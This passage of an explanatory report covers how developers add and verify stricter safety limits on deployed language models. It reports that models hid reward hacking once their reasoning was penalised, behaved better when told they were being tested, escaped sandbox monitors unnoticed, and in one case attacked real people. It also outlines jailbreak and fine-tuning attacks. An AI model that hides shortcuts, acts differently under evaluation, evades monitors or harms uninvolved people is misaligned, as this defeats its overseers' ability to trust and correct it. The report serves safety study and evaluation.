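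To test how well CourtGuard adapts to a new rule, the researchers replaced its safety policies with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. Without any training, it classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, the same as the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. An ordinary model of the same size, used as a plain judge, got 86 right. That difference of four edits is small, and vandalism may be easy to recognise without reading a policy. The researchers also gave the system the text of European law and tested it on 33 privacy and copyright cases. A legal expert agreed with its reasoning and verdict in 93.9% of them.

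On eight sets of safety tests, CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 82% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and 86% for WildGuard, a conventional trained filter. Accuracy also depended on the wording and coverage of the policies. When the researchers added OpenAI's usage policies to a general safety standard, accuracy on one test rose from 84.0% to 88.7%.

These filters are still far from stopping 99 violations in 100. Across all eight tests, CourtGuard caught 86% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 68% and wrongly flagged 8%. If these rates applied to the hypothetical chatbot, CourtGuard would miss about 14 violations and block 1.5 million harmless requests a day. Ordinary traffic is much easier to classify than these tests, which include many cases chosen to be confusing, so the real number of blocked requests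 should be far lower, but there is less reason to expect fewer missed violations.

### Adding rules in stages

BabelGuard, first released in May 2026 as ML-Guard, combines the two approaches. Its larger version reads the rule and was also trained on examples of many such rules. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ML-BENCH&GUARD*, took the rules from 17 laws and policy documents in 13 countries and regions, and had language models write requests that broke or followed each one.

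The researchers also simulated a change in the law. They withheld a random 10% of the rules, trained the filter on the rest, and then added the withheld rules in a second round of training. The second round included about five examples for each old rule, so that the filter would still apply them.

This makes it possible to compare supplying a new rule's text with training on the rule. Before the second round, the filter's average F1 score on cases involving the withheld rules was 0.61 without the rule's text and 0.75 with it. After the second round, it scored 0.97 on plain requests, 0.90 on disguised requests and 0.67 on chatbot answers, an average of about 0.85. Supplying the text therefore produced more than half of the total improvement, and training produced the rest. The filter's scores on the old rules barely changed after the update, so it doesn't seem to have forgotten them.

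BabelGuard also did better overall than the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model when both had the text of the relevant rule.

| Test | BabelGuard, violations caught / harmless cases flagged | gpt-oss-safeguard, violations caught / harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 99% / 6% | 94% / 27% |
| Requests disguised as professional enquiries | 97% / 19% | 72% / 0% |
| Chatbot answers | 49% / 0% | 44% / 0% |

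The comparison favours BabelGuard, because its training examples came from the same rules and templates as the test requests. Both filters missed about half the violations in answers. The researchers wrote those answers to be borderline, and even individual human annotators agreed with the official label only 72.6% of the time. An entirely new body of law may also be harder to enforce than the withheld rules, which came from the same documents as the other rules. Zhao and colleagues describe that case as an open problem.

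### The delay from each check

Filters that reason before they decide take longer and need more chips. Zhao and colleagues timed several filters on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. The last column shows how many A100s the hypothetical chatbot would need to check 10 million requests a day at those speeds.

| Filter | Reads the rule? | Seconds per check | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard, 1.5 billion weights | no | 0.055 | about 6 |
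| BabelGuard, 7 billion weights | yes | 1.46 | about 170 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion weights | yes | 13.3 | about 1,500 |

At $4 per chip-hour, the rate used earlier for training costs, the smallest filter would cost about $600 a day and the largest almost $150,000. A company could probably lower these costs considerably by optimising its servers for the task. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that CourtGuard is also slow, because a two-round debate and a verdict take five calls to a language model.

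The delay depends heavily on how much the filter writes. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), filters that didn't reason took 0.019 seconds on eight chips. Unrestricted reasoning made them 171% slower, but limiting the reasoning to one sentence made them 35% slower. In the same study, reasoning helped filters apply custom policies, and longer reasoning added little benefit. The filter in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) writes an argument that the content is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It took 0.664 seconds per example on a newer chip, about ten times as long as a filter without reasoning.

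A later version of that filter does the same reasoning in its internal activity instead of writing it out. According to *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), this made a verdict without an explanation 133 times faster for single requests and 23 times faster in batches of 50. Three similar filters became 9 to 13 times faster. The developer can still have the filter reconstruct its reasoning in words, for example when a user appeals, but doing so loses much of the speed gain.

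Companies also save time by running slow filters on only some content. OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find content on subjects such as biology or self-harm, then runs Safety Reasoner only on that content. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some of its launches. If a fast first stage forwarded 5.5% of the hypothetical chatbot's traffic, as Anthropic's probe does, the largest filter in the table would need about 85 chips instead of 1,500.

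The second stage never receives the violations that the first stage misses, so both have to catch nearly all the violations they receive. If each stage catches 99.5%, together they catch 99%, which is just enough for the chatbot to meet its limit. If the first stage catches only 98%, the chatbot can't meet the limit, however accurate the second stage is.

OpenAI sometimes also runs Safety Reasoner in parallel with the chatbot, so users don't have to wait for the verdict. It can still intervene when it detects unsafe content. But if the verdict arrives after the user has read a forbidden answer, that answer counts towards the limit of one violation a day.

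## Does the change last when the model is updated or copied?

A separate filter keeps working when the developer updates the chatbot's weights. A rule fine-tuned into the weights is less likely to last, because the model will probably go through more training. The developer may train it to write better code, and business customers may fine-tune it on their own documents. If the weights are public, anyone can change them.

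### How later training undoes a safety rule

The fine-tuning methods described earlier train a model to be useful while keeping harm below a limit. Later training usually leaves out that limit. If an insurer fine-tunes a chatbot on its claims records, the training rewards only how well the model predicts the text in those records. Some changes to the weights will improve those predictions but also weaken the model's refusals, and nothing in the data corrects for this.

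By January 2024, researchers had documented that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) covered two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples removed most of their refusals, and fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened them, though less. Both models are now long out of date, but newer experiments have found the same weakness.

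In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers started with models that complied with none of a set of harmful requests after safety training. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with the safety training did less damage than choosing at random, but the models still complied with more than 52% of the harmful requests. At that rate, the hypothetical chatbot would commit more than 5,200 violations a day instead of one, unless a filter caught them.

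Training on a narrow subject can also change behaviour elsewhere. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which fine-tuning on insecure computer code made a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The same code had little effect when the examples presented it as teaching material, and one model family, Qwen 2.5, barely changed in the original study. When Dickson repeated the experiment on nine open models in 2025, the rate of bad answers rose only from 0.07% to 0.68%. A rise this small is easy to miss, because at a rate of 0.68% a 100-question test has about an even chance of finding no bad answers.

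### Do models return to their original behaviour?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards the behaviour it learned in pre-training, an effect the paper calls elasticity. This happens only during training, so a model doesn't drift while it is in use.

Their theory treats a language model as a compressed version of its training data. A model of limited size can't fit all the data perfectly, so it fits the largest dataset best. When a developer adds a small new dataset, the fit to each older one worsens roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

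|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔKL₂.

Here |D₁| is the amount of pre-training data, |D₂| is the amount of safety data, and each ΔKL is the increase in the distance between the model's behaviour and that dataset. If there is 100,000 times as much pre-training data as safety data, the model moves about 100,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same pull. The proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical pattern and that the model fits all the datasets jointly, whereas developers train on one dataset after another.

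In one of two kinds of experiment, the researchers saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones. Moving a model back toward an earlier snapshot was easier, with lower training error in all 27 comparisons across three datasets and three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327.

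In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster before levelling off. In tests on Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the initial decline was faster in larger models. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, with more pre-training.

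These results are good evidence that a small amount of training can reverse a retrofit, but weaker evidence that elasticity is the reason. Unsafe examples would make a model less safe even without any pull from pre-training, and the largest model in the second experiment had only 7 billion weights. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they lacked the resources to follow elasticity through the whole of pre-training and alignment. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists elasticity as one of several explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and that it depends on a small share of the weights.

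Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on models with 2 to 8 billion weights and found that bad behaviour is fragile too. Models that they had trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of harmless training. In the simplest version of their theory, a training step changes the probability of a safe answer, p, in proportion to

p(1 − p) · (R + D), where R = −p · Σaᵢ² + (1 − p) · Σbᵢ².

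D is the effect of the new training data, and R is the tendency to rebound. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in safe answers, and the bᵢ are the corresponding probabilities in unsafe answers. In a model that nearly always answers safely, p is close to 1 and R is negative, so R works against safety. Its size depends on how repetitive the safe answers are. If every refusal starts with the same token, Σaᵢ² is 1 for that first token. If ten openings are equally likely, the sum is 0.1, and the rebound is about a tenth as strong.

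The experimental results matched the direction of this prediction. Models that learned to refuse from a fixed template lost their safety fastest, and those that learned from refusals in many styles lost it most slowly, even when the later training used only harmless Alpaca examples. This is another argument against the short, fixed refusals used in the safety-tax experiments.

Huang and colleagues also trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. A pull towards pre-training alone doesn't explain this. Given this faster relearning, a developer who loses a rule in an update should be able to restore it with less training than it first took. The same applies to bad behaviour, so a model that seems repaired may relapse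 after a few steps of harmful training. The theory covers short fine-tuning runs, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

A developer who controls the later training can include examples of the old rule in each run, as BabelGuard's developers did for their filter, and retest afterwards. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity theory to individual training examples, which could help a developer leave out the most damaging ones. The results with 100 harmless examples suggest that selection alone won't be enough. Changes made before or during pre-training, such as data filtering, may last longer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding more positive text about AI to the pre-training data still improved behaviour after later fine-tuning.

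### Shortened models for phones and cars

A model can also lose its safeguards when someone makes it smaller or faster. Neural networks process information in a series of layers, and a device with little memory or power may skip some of them. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) studied how this affects safeguards in models that read both images and text.

The researchers' main test model, LLaVA-1.5, uses a 24-layer image encoder to turn a picture into numbers that a language model can read. The language model normally receives the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer. The researchers gave it the output of an earlier layer instead and combined a harmless picture with a harmful question. In one example, the normal model refused to explain how to make a bomb, while the altered model began to give instructions. LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision had the same weakness.

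In the university's announcement, the senior researcher, Amit Roy-Chowdhury, says some skipped layers are essential for preventing unsafe answers. The paper's explanation is a little different. Safety training had covered only the usual layer's output, so output from any other layer was unfamiliar to the language model, and its refusals didn't carry over. A rule can fail this way even if none of the skipped layers contained it.

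To repair the model, Bachu and colleagues repeated the safety training with the output of the earlier layer as input, using a reward model and a KL penalty. They did not change the image encoder and trained only a small LoRA correction to the language model, on two to four graphics cards. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers, averaged over exits from all the layers and, separately, over exits from the last eight.

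| Test questions | All layers, before / after | Last eight layers, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts assembled by the team | 64.6% / 38.0% | 48.5% / 21.3% |
| Jailbreak-V28K | 50.6% / 10.5% | 48.6% / 3.5% |
| AdvBench with everyday photos | 62.7% / 42.4% | 51.2% / 21.6% |

In the university's announcement, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, Bernstein (2025) wrote that the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous questions. The table doesn't support that, since the average rate was still between 10% and 42%. The results for the last eight layers are better, and they matter more in practice because the model answered about 74% of ordinary picture questions correctly with exits from those layers. With exits from the first eight, it answered only 25% correctly, so few people would want to use it that way. The repair reduced average accuracy only slightly, from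 48.7% to 48.2%.

The repair works one layer at a time, so a developer has to know at which layer a device will cut the model short. Bachu and colleagues left a single repair for all layers to future work, partly because it might reduce usefulness. They also shortened only the image encoder, not the much larger language model, so the study only partly tests the compression a phone might need. Earlier research they cite did find that skipping a few layers made text-only models easier to attack.

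Protecting a few important layers probably wouldn't solve the problem. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested interventions at different depths in two models and got the best results in the middle layers, but the differences were small. In one model, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with an intervention in the middle layers, 23.8% in the late layers and 26.8% in the early ones. A developer who releases a compressed version therefore needs to test that version, because results from the full model may not apply to it.

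### Copies outside the developer's control

Some business customers pin their products to a specific version of a hosted model because an update could change answers they have already tested. A pinned version does not get any retrofit made to the newer weights. But it still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can put a new filter in front of it or set a date for switching it off.

A model on a phone or in a car is harder to reach. It can run offline, without the monitoring that a cloud service provides. The manufacturer can send an update, but only devices that connect will receive it, and some owners will postpone or refuse it.

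Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer depends on them to update their copies. It can publish a patch, perhaps as small as the half-megabyte prefix described earlier, but users have to install it. Even well-meaning users may skip it if it makes the model slower or more likely to refuse harmless requests, and someone who wants the model for a forbidden purpose has no reason to install it.

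The developer can also stop distributing the old version, which prevents new downloads from the official source but doesn't remove copies from other websites or private computers. A stricter licence can apply to future releases, but it may not bind people who already have the model, because some common open licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable. EU duties for open releases bind the provider, who can't recall copies that others have downloaded. These measures can still reduce accidental harm, since established companies tend to install patches and respect licences, but they do much less to limit deliberate misuse.

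*What does a four-year-old DAN prompt tell us about AI safety regulation*, from Failure First, a small independent testing project, describes attacks on DeepSeek-R1 1.5B. An old jailbreak that tells a model to play a character without rules worked 60% of the time, and attacks that escalate over several messages worked 80% to 90% of the time. The model remains freely available and in wide use. With only 1.5 billion weights, it probably can't do much harm, but a more capable model would be just as hard to recall.

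Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, so that an open model wouldn't need a patch later. Researchers at the University of Waterloo built TamperBench, which tests such defences by simulating different attacks on open-weight models. According to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the defences available so far don't appear strong enough to keep a model safe after its public release.

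### "You can't patch yesterday's AI"

In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that this problem will grow. Old language models are easy to jailbreak today, and Mcmurchie predicts that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model of 2026, will be trivial to jailbreak in 2035. Some of its abilities, especially in biology, may be just as dangerous then. Safety research in the meantime will improve new models without changing the old copies. Mcmurchie expects an open equivalent of Fable in 2027 and is more concerned about that than about Fable itself. Mcmurchie argues that when millions of people can use such a model, an unlikely disaster becomes inevitable.

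The title is about right for downloaded copies but too strong for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company can add newer filters to those models or withdraw them. The post's examples of possible disasters, which include crashing a country's air traffic control systems, are guesses by its own account and don't show that any current model could cause such a disaster.

How inevitable a disaster is depends on the numbers. Suppose a million people have a copy, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The probability of at least one disaster is

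1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%

in a year, and about 63% over ten years. If better defences in the outside world halve each person's chance every year, the ten-year figure falls to about 18%. These inputs are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but the comparison shows how much depends on whether defences improve quickly.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute still jailbroke every system it tested, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and Davies credited the gains to engineering work on safeguards. An old copy of an open-weight model doesn't get these improved safeguards unless its owner adds them.

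Defences outside the model can protect people from old copies as well as new ones. If software companies fix the weaknesses that a 2026 model can find, that model will be less useful for hacking in 2035. But Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that even very capable AI won't find and fix them all, because programs never specify exactly what people want and many belong to larger systems whose owners don't share code with one another. Saxe adds that fixing every bug still wouldn't stop every cyberattack. Biological threats are harder to defend against. Vaccines and controls on dangerous materials can help, but they take longer to develop and deploy than software fixes.

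Most users move on to newer models, which reduces accidental harm from outdated safeguards. But someone planning an attack can choose any model that still works, and today's large models will become easier to run as computing gets cheaper. An old copy adds little danger if newer open models are more capable and just as easy to misuse, though the newer models then pose the greater danger. If newer models have better safeguards, the old copy becomes more attractive to an attacker.

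Mcmurchie's argument is therefore strongest for open models with dangerous biological knowledge, and weaker for hacking, where defenders can at least fix some of the vulnerable systems. For biology, the developer's best chance to act is before release, by filtering the training data or keeping the weights private.

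## How can a developer show that the stricter limit is met?

After a retrofit, and again after each later update, the developer has to show that the system meets the new limit. Testing is the obvious way to do this, but it takes many tests to measure violations that a strict limit makes rare.

### How many tests does a limit need?

If a system breaks the rule on a fraction p of forbidden requests, the probability that it gets through n independent tests without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the developer needs enough tests that a system at the limit τ would pass no more than 5% of the time:

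(1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − τ) ≈ 3/τ.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − τ) is close to −τ when τ is small. About 300 requests without a violation would support a limit of 1%. The hypothetical chatbot has to meet a limit of 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 requests without a violation. China's national standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which is more than enough for its 10% limit. But a perfect score on all 2,000 would only support a limit of 0.15%.

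A chatbot needs to be well under the limit to have a good chance of passing. At half the limit, it would fail the 30,000-request test 78% of the time, and at a tenth of the limit, 26% of the time. To make failing by chance less likely, the developer can use a larger test that accepts some violations at the same confidence, one with about 47,000 requests or two with about 63,000. But the developer has to choose the size in advance and count every attempt, because a chatbot exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once if it is tested ten times with new requests each time.

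Few companies would have people read 30,000 answers, so another model usually has to grade them. If the grader misses one violation in five, the developer needs 37,500 requests instead of 30,000. False alarms are less of a problem, because people can recheck the answers the grader flags.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

The calculation assumes that each test is an independent draw from the forbidden requests that users will send. A language model can write 30,000 requests quickly, but they may amount to 300 ideas with 100 rewordings each. If the chatbot responds to every rewording of an idea in the same way, the developer has in effect run 300 tests, which can support a limit of 1% but no stricter.

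The test result also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the chatbot breaks the rule on 0.001% of plainly worded requests and 0.2% of disguised ones. If one forbidden request in ten is disguised in real use, the overall violation rate is about 0.021%, twice the limit. If only one in a hundred is disguised in the test set, the rate there is about 0.003%, and the chatbot has a 41% chance of answering all 30,000 requests without a violation.

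A developer can get a more realistic mix by taking test requests from its own records. Only 0.1% of the chatbot's requests are forbidden, so finding 30,000 of them means searching about 30 million requests, or three days' traffic. Only a classifier can search that many, and it will tend to miss the disguised requests that matter most.

Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption, because attackers look for requests that work. At a violation rate of 0.01% per request, a program that sends 10,000 different requests has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse or share the successful request. If 50 people send it once a day, the chatbot commits 50 violations a day, even though it passed the test.

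For deliberate attacks, the more useful measurement is how much work a successful attack takes, such as the seven hours Davies reported for jailbreaking some models. A developer can't convert hours of effort into violations per day without knowing how many people will attack the system and how hard they will try. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's leading models, evaluates the coverage of the model's misuse safeguards separately from their resistance to attack.

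### Do two safeguards multiply?

Few single safeguards achieve the hundredfold reduction that the chatbot needs, so a developer would probably combine two. Suppose fine-tuning leaves 10% of the original violations, and a filter misses 10% of violations. Multiplying the two gives 1%, which is just enough. But the correct calculation is

share remaining = P(fine-tuning fails) × P(filter fails, given that fine-tuning failed).

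The last term is 10% only if the two safeguards fail independently. If the filter misses half of what gets past the fine-tuning, 5% of the violations remain, and the chatbot commits five a day instead of one. Testing the filter separately might not reveal this, as the following breakdown of 100 original violations shows.

| Original violations | Filter catches | Filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that fine-tuning prevents | 85 | 5 |
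| 10 that get past fine-tuning | 5 | 5 |

The filter misses 10 of the 100 requests, so its miss rate is still 10%. The fine-tuned model would refuse five of those ten anyway, but its answers to the other five reach users.

Two safeguards often miss the same violations because the same disguise or unfamiliar language can get a violation past both, especially if the developer trained them on the same examples. Safeguards that make different mistakes, such as Anthropic's probe and separate classifier, work better together. If the developer knows only that each safeguard misses 10% of violations, the share that gets past both could be anything from 0% to 10%.

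The developer therefore has to test the whole system, or at least test the filter on violations that got past the fine-tuned model. Testing the filter this way takes about as many requests as testing the whole system. After fine-tuning, the chatbot breaks the rule on 0.1% of forbidden requests, so the filter has to catch 90% of those violations to meet the stricter limit. Catching 30 out of 30 would show this with 95% confidence, but the developer would have to send the fine-tuned model about 30,000 forbidden requests to get 30 violations.

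### When a retrofit distorts its own measurement

Training can change the evidence a developer uses to check its results. Reasoning models write out their working, which a monitor can read for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised a model for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

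Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's finished solutions rose by 26% during the run. A developer who counted only mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If actual shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The penalised run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

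The KL penalty, a standard part of fine-tuning that keeps the new model close to the old one, may cause a similar problem. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the task. One possible reason is that the penalty favours text like the old model's, and the old model's reasoning described honest work. Removing the penalty isn't an obvious solution, because models trained without it showed more misconduct in other tests.

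Song and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in unlearning, where training a model to lower its audit score hid the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some measurements out of training. With a coding agent, for example, the developer could penalise shortcuts in the finished code and use the agent's written reasoning only for checking.

### Models that suspect a test

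A test is also less useful if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs.

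A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it, and it may behave the same way whether or not it does. But discarding every run in which the model mentions a test wouldn't solve the problem. That would remove 96% of the runs, and the model might still suspect a test in the rest. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, was often aware of being evaluated but didn't always say so.

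Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take shortcuts. Some prompts began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Took a shortcut, without the line | Took a shortcut, with the line |
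|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, the newer model took shortcuts about 40% less often than the older one, but with it the apparent reduction was 87%. A developer comparing a model before and after an update could overestimate the improvement in the same way if the update also made the model better at recognising tests. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

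If the chatbot's real violation rate were five times its rate in tests, which is about the ratio for Fable 5.2, the developer would have to show a test rate of 0.002%. That would take 150,000 requests without a violation. But nobody knows the ratio for the chatbot, and it might be below one.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. This may explain part of peralice's result, since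 the added line disclosed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, so its results can make it look safer or less safe than it is. Developers rarely publish an estimate of the difference. For its report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the report for giving little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

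An apparent improvement can be hard to interpret. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real, uninvolved people. Newer models behaved better when researchers recreated the situation, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was due to better training or to the models recognizing that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

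Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, advise against excusing a model that breaks a rule in a test because it thought nothing was real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A developer following this advice would count a violation in the 30,000-request test whatever the model believed at the time.

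### Monitoring real traffic

Real use avoids some of these problems, because the requests are genuine and give the model fewer signs of a test. The chatbot receives 10,000 forbidden requests a day, so three days without a violation would provide as much evidence as the 30,000 tests. But violations are hard to find. If the chatbot only just meets the limit, there is one violation in every 10 million requests, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 random conversations has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one.

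Companies therefore use automated monitors to select what people should review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the company's internal traffic. Probes read the model's internal activity, a second model reviews its behaviour, and AI agents investigate before people respond. OpenAI also tests these monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which gives some idea of how much they miss. If the chatbot's monitor finds half of all violations, the developer needs six days without a detected violation instead of three. The monitor should also work differently from the live filter, because a copy of the filter would miss the same violations.

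Monitoring is getting harder, too. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a model can do) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the decline has been faster than they anticipated.

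### Staged release and regression tests

In a staged release, the developer gives the retrofitted system to a small share of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad retrofit, but the early stages provide little evidence that the system meets a strict limit. The table shows how long the chatbot would have to run without a violation at each stage to show that it meets the limit, assuming that the monitor finds every violation.

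| Share of traffic | Forbidden requests per day | Days to support a 1% limit | Days to support a 0.01% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.03 | 3 |

A three-day release to 1% of traffic would probably reveal a retrofit that had failed completely, because the old violation rate would produce about three violations. But it couldn't distinguish a chatbot that meets the new limit from one that exceeds it tenfold. The first days may also look better than later ones, because people who get a refusal may later reword their request, and attackers may not notice the new version until it reaches everyone.

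Regression testing means rerunning the same tests after every change to check that nothing has got worse. For the chatbot, the tests would cover forbidden requests, harmless requests and ordinary skills, since an update can make it worse at handling any of these. The developer can add each jailbreak it discovers, along with variations on it. Regression tests can show that an old weakness hasn't returned, but they can't find new ones, and they become less informative if the test requests leak into the training data.

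OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, in which auditors look for bad behaviour. Combining such methods makes sense because they have different weaknesses. Fixed tests are repeatable but may be unrealistic, and monitoring is realistic but finds problems only after they occur.

### Safety cases

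A safety case is a written argument, based on all this evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and doubts for each. Anthropic structured its 2025 pilot risk report this way. One claim was that its models had only weak abilities to deceive people on complex tasks. The company said it lacked high confidence in how well its tests had brought out those abilities, and it separately considered whether deception could have distorted the results.

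For the chatbot, the main claim would be that it commits no more than one violation a day. The supporting claims might be that 30,000 realistic requests produced no violation, that the filter works on what gets past the fine-tuning, and that an independent monitor has found no violations in live traffic. Deliberate attacks would need a separate argument, based on how much effort they take and how quickly the developer can respond to a new one.

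These claims can become outdated, so the developer should state in advance what would reopen the case, such as a model update, a widely shared jailbreak, or a change in who uses the chatbot. The evidence itself may also need correcting. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that red teamers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. This considerably weakens the argument for readers who had assumed that the whole system withstood the attacks.

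The developer usually writes its own safety case and has an interest in the conclusion, so outside checks are valuable. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff would work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce promises independent findings for both the company and the public in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Regulators can also run their own tests, as they did with a Tesla update.

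## How have AI companies tightened safeguards on models in service?

When a test or an incident exposes a problem in a model already in use, the developer has to decide how much of the service to restrict while it works on a repair. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues list ways to limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what they use it for or what it can do, along with the option of shutting it down.

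A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour, and some people use the extra capacity to run AI agents that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap but exempts pre-approved customers such as emergency services. Several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding restrictions against them, it lifts the cap. Without the approved list, it would have had to either slow down emergency services too or let the attackers keep the extra capacity. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want companies to decide beforehand what will trigger a restriction, who can order it and what customers will use instead. They also want customer contracts to allow such restrictions.

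### Routing and retraining in ChatGPT

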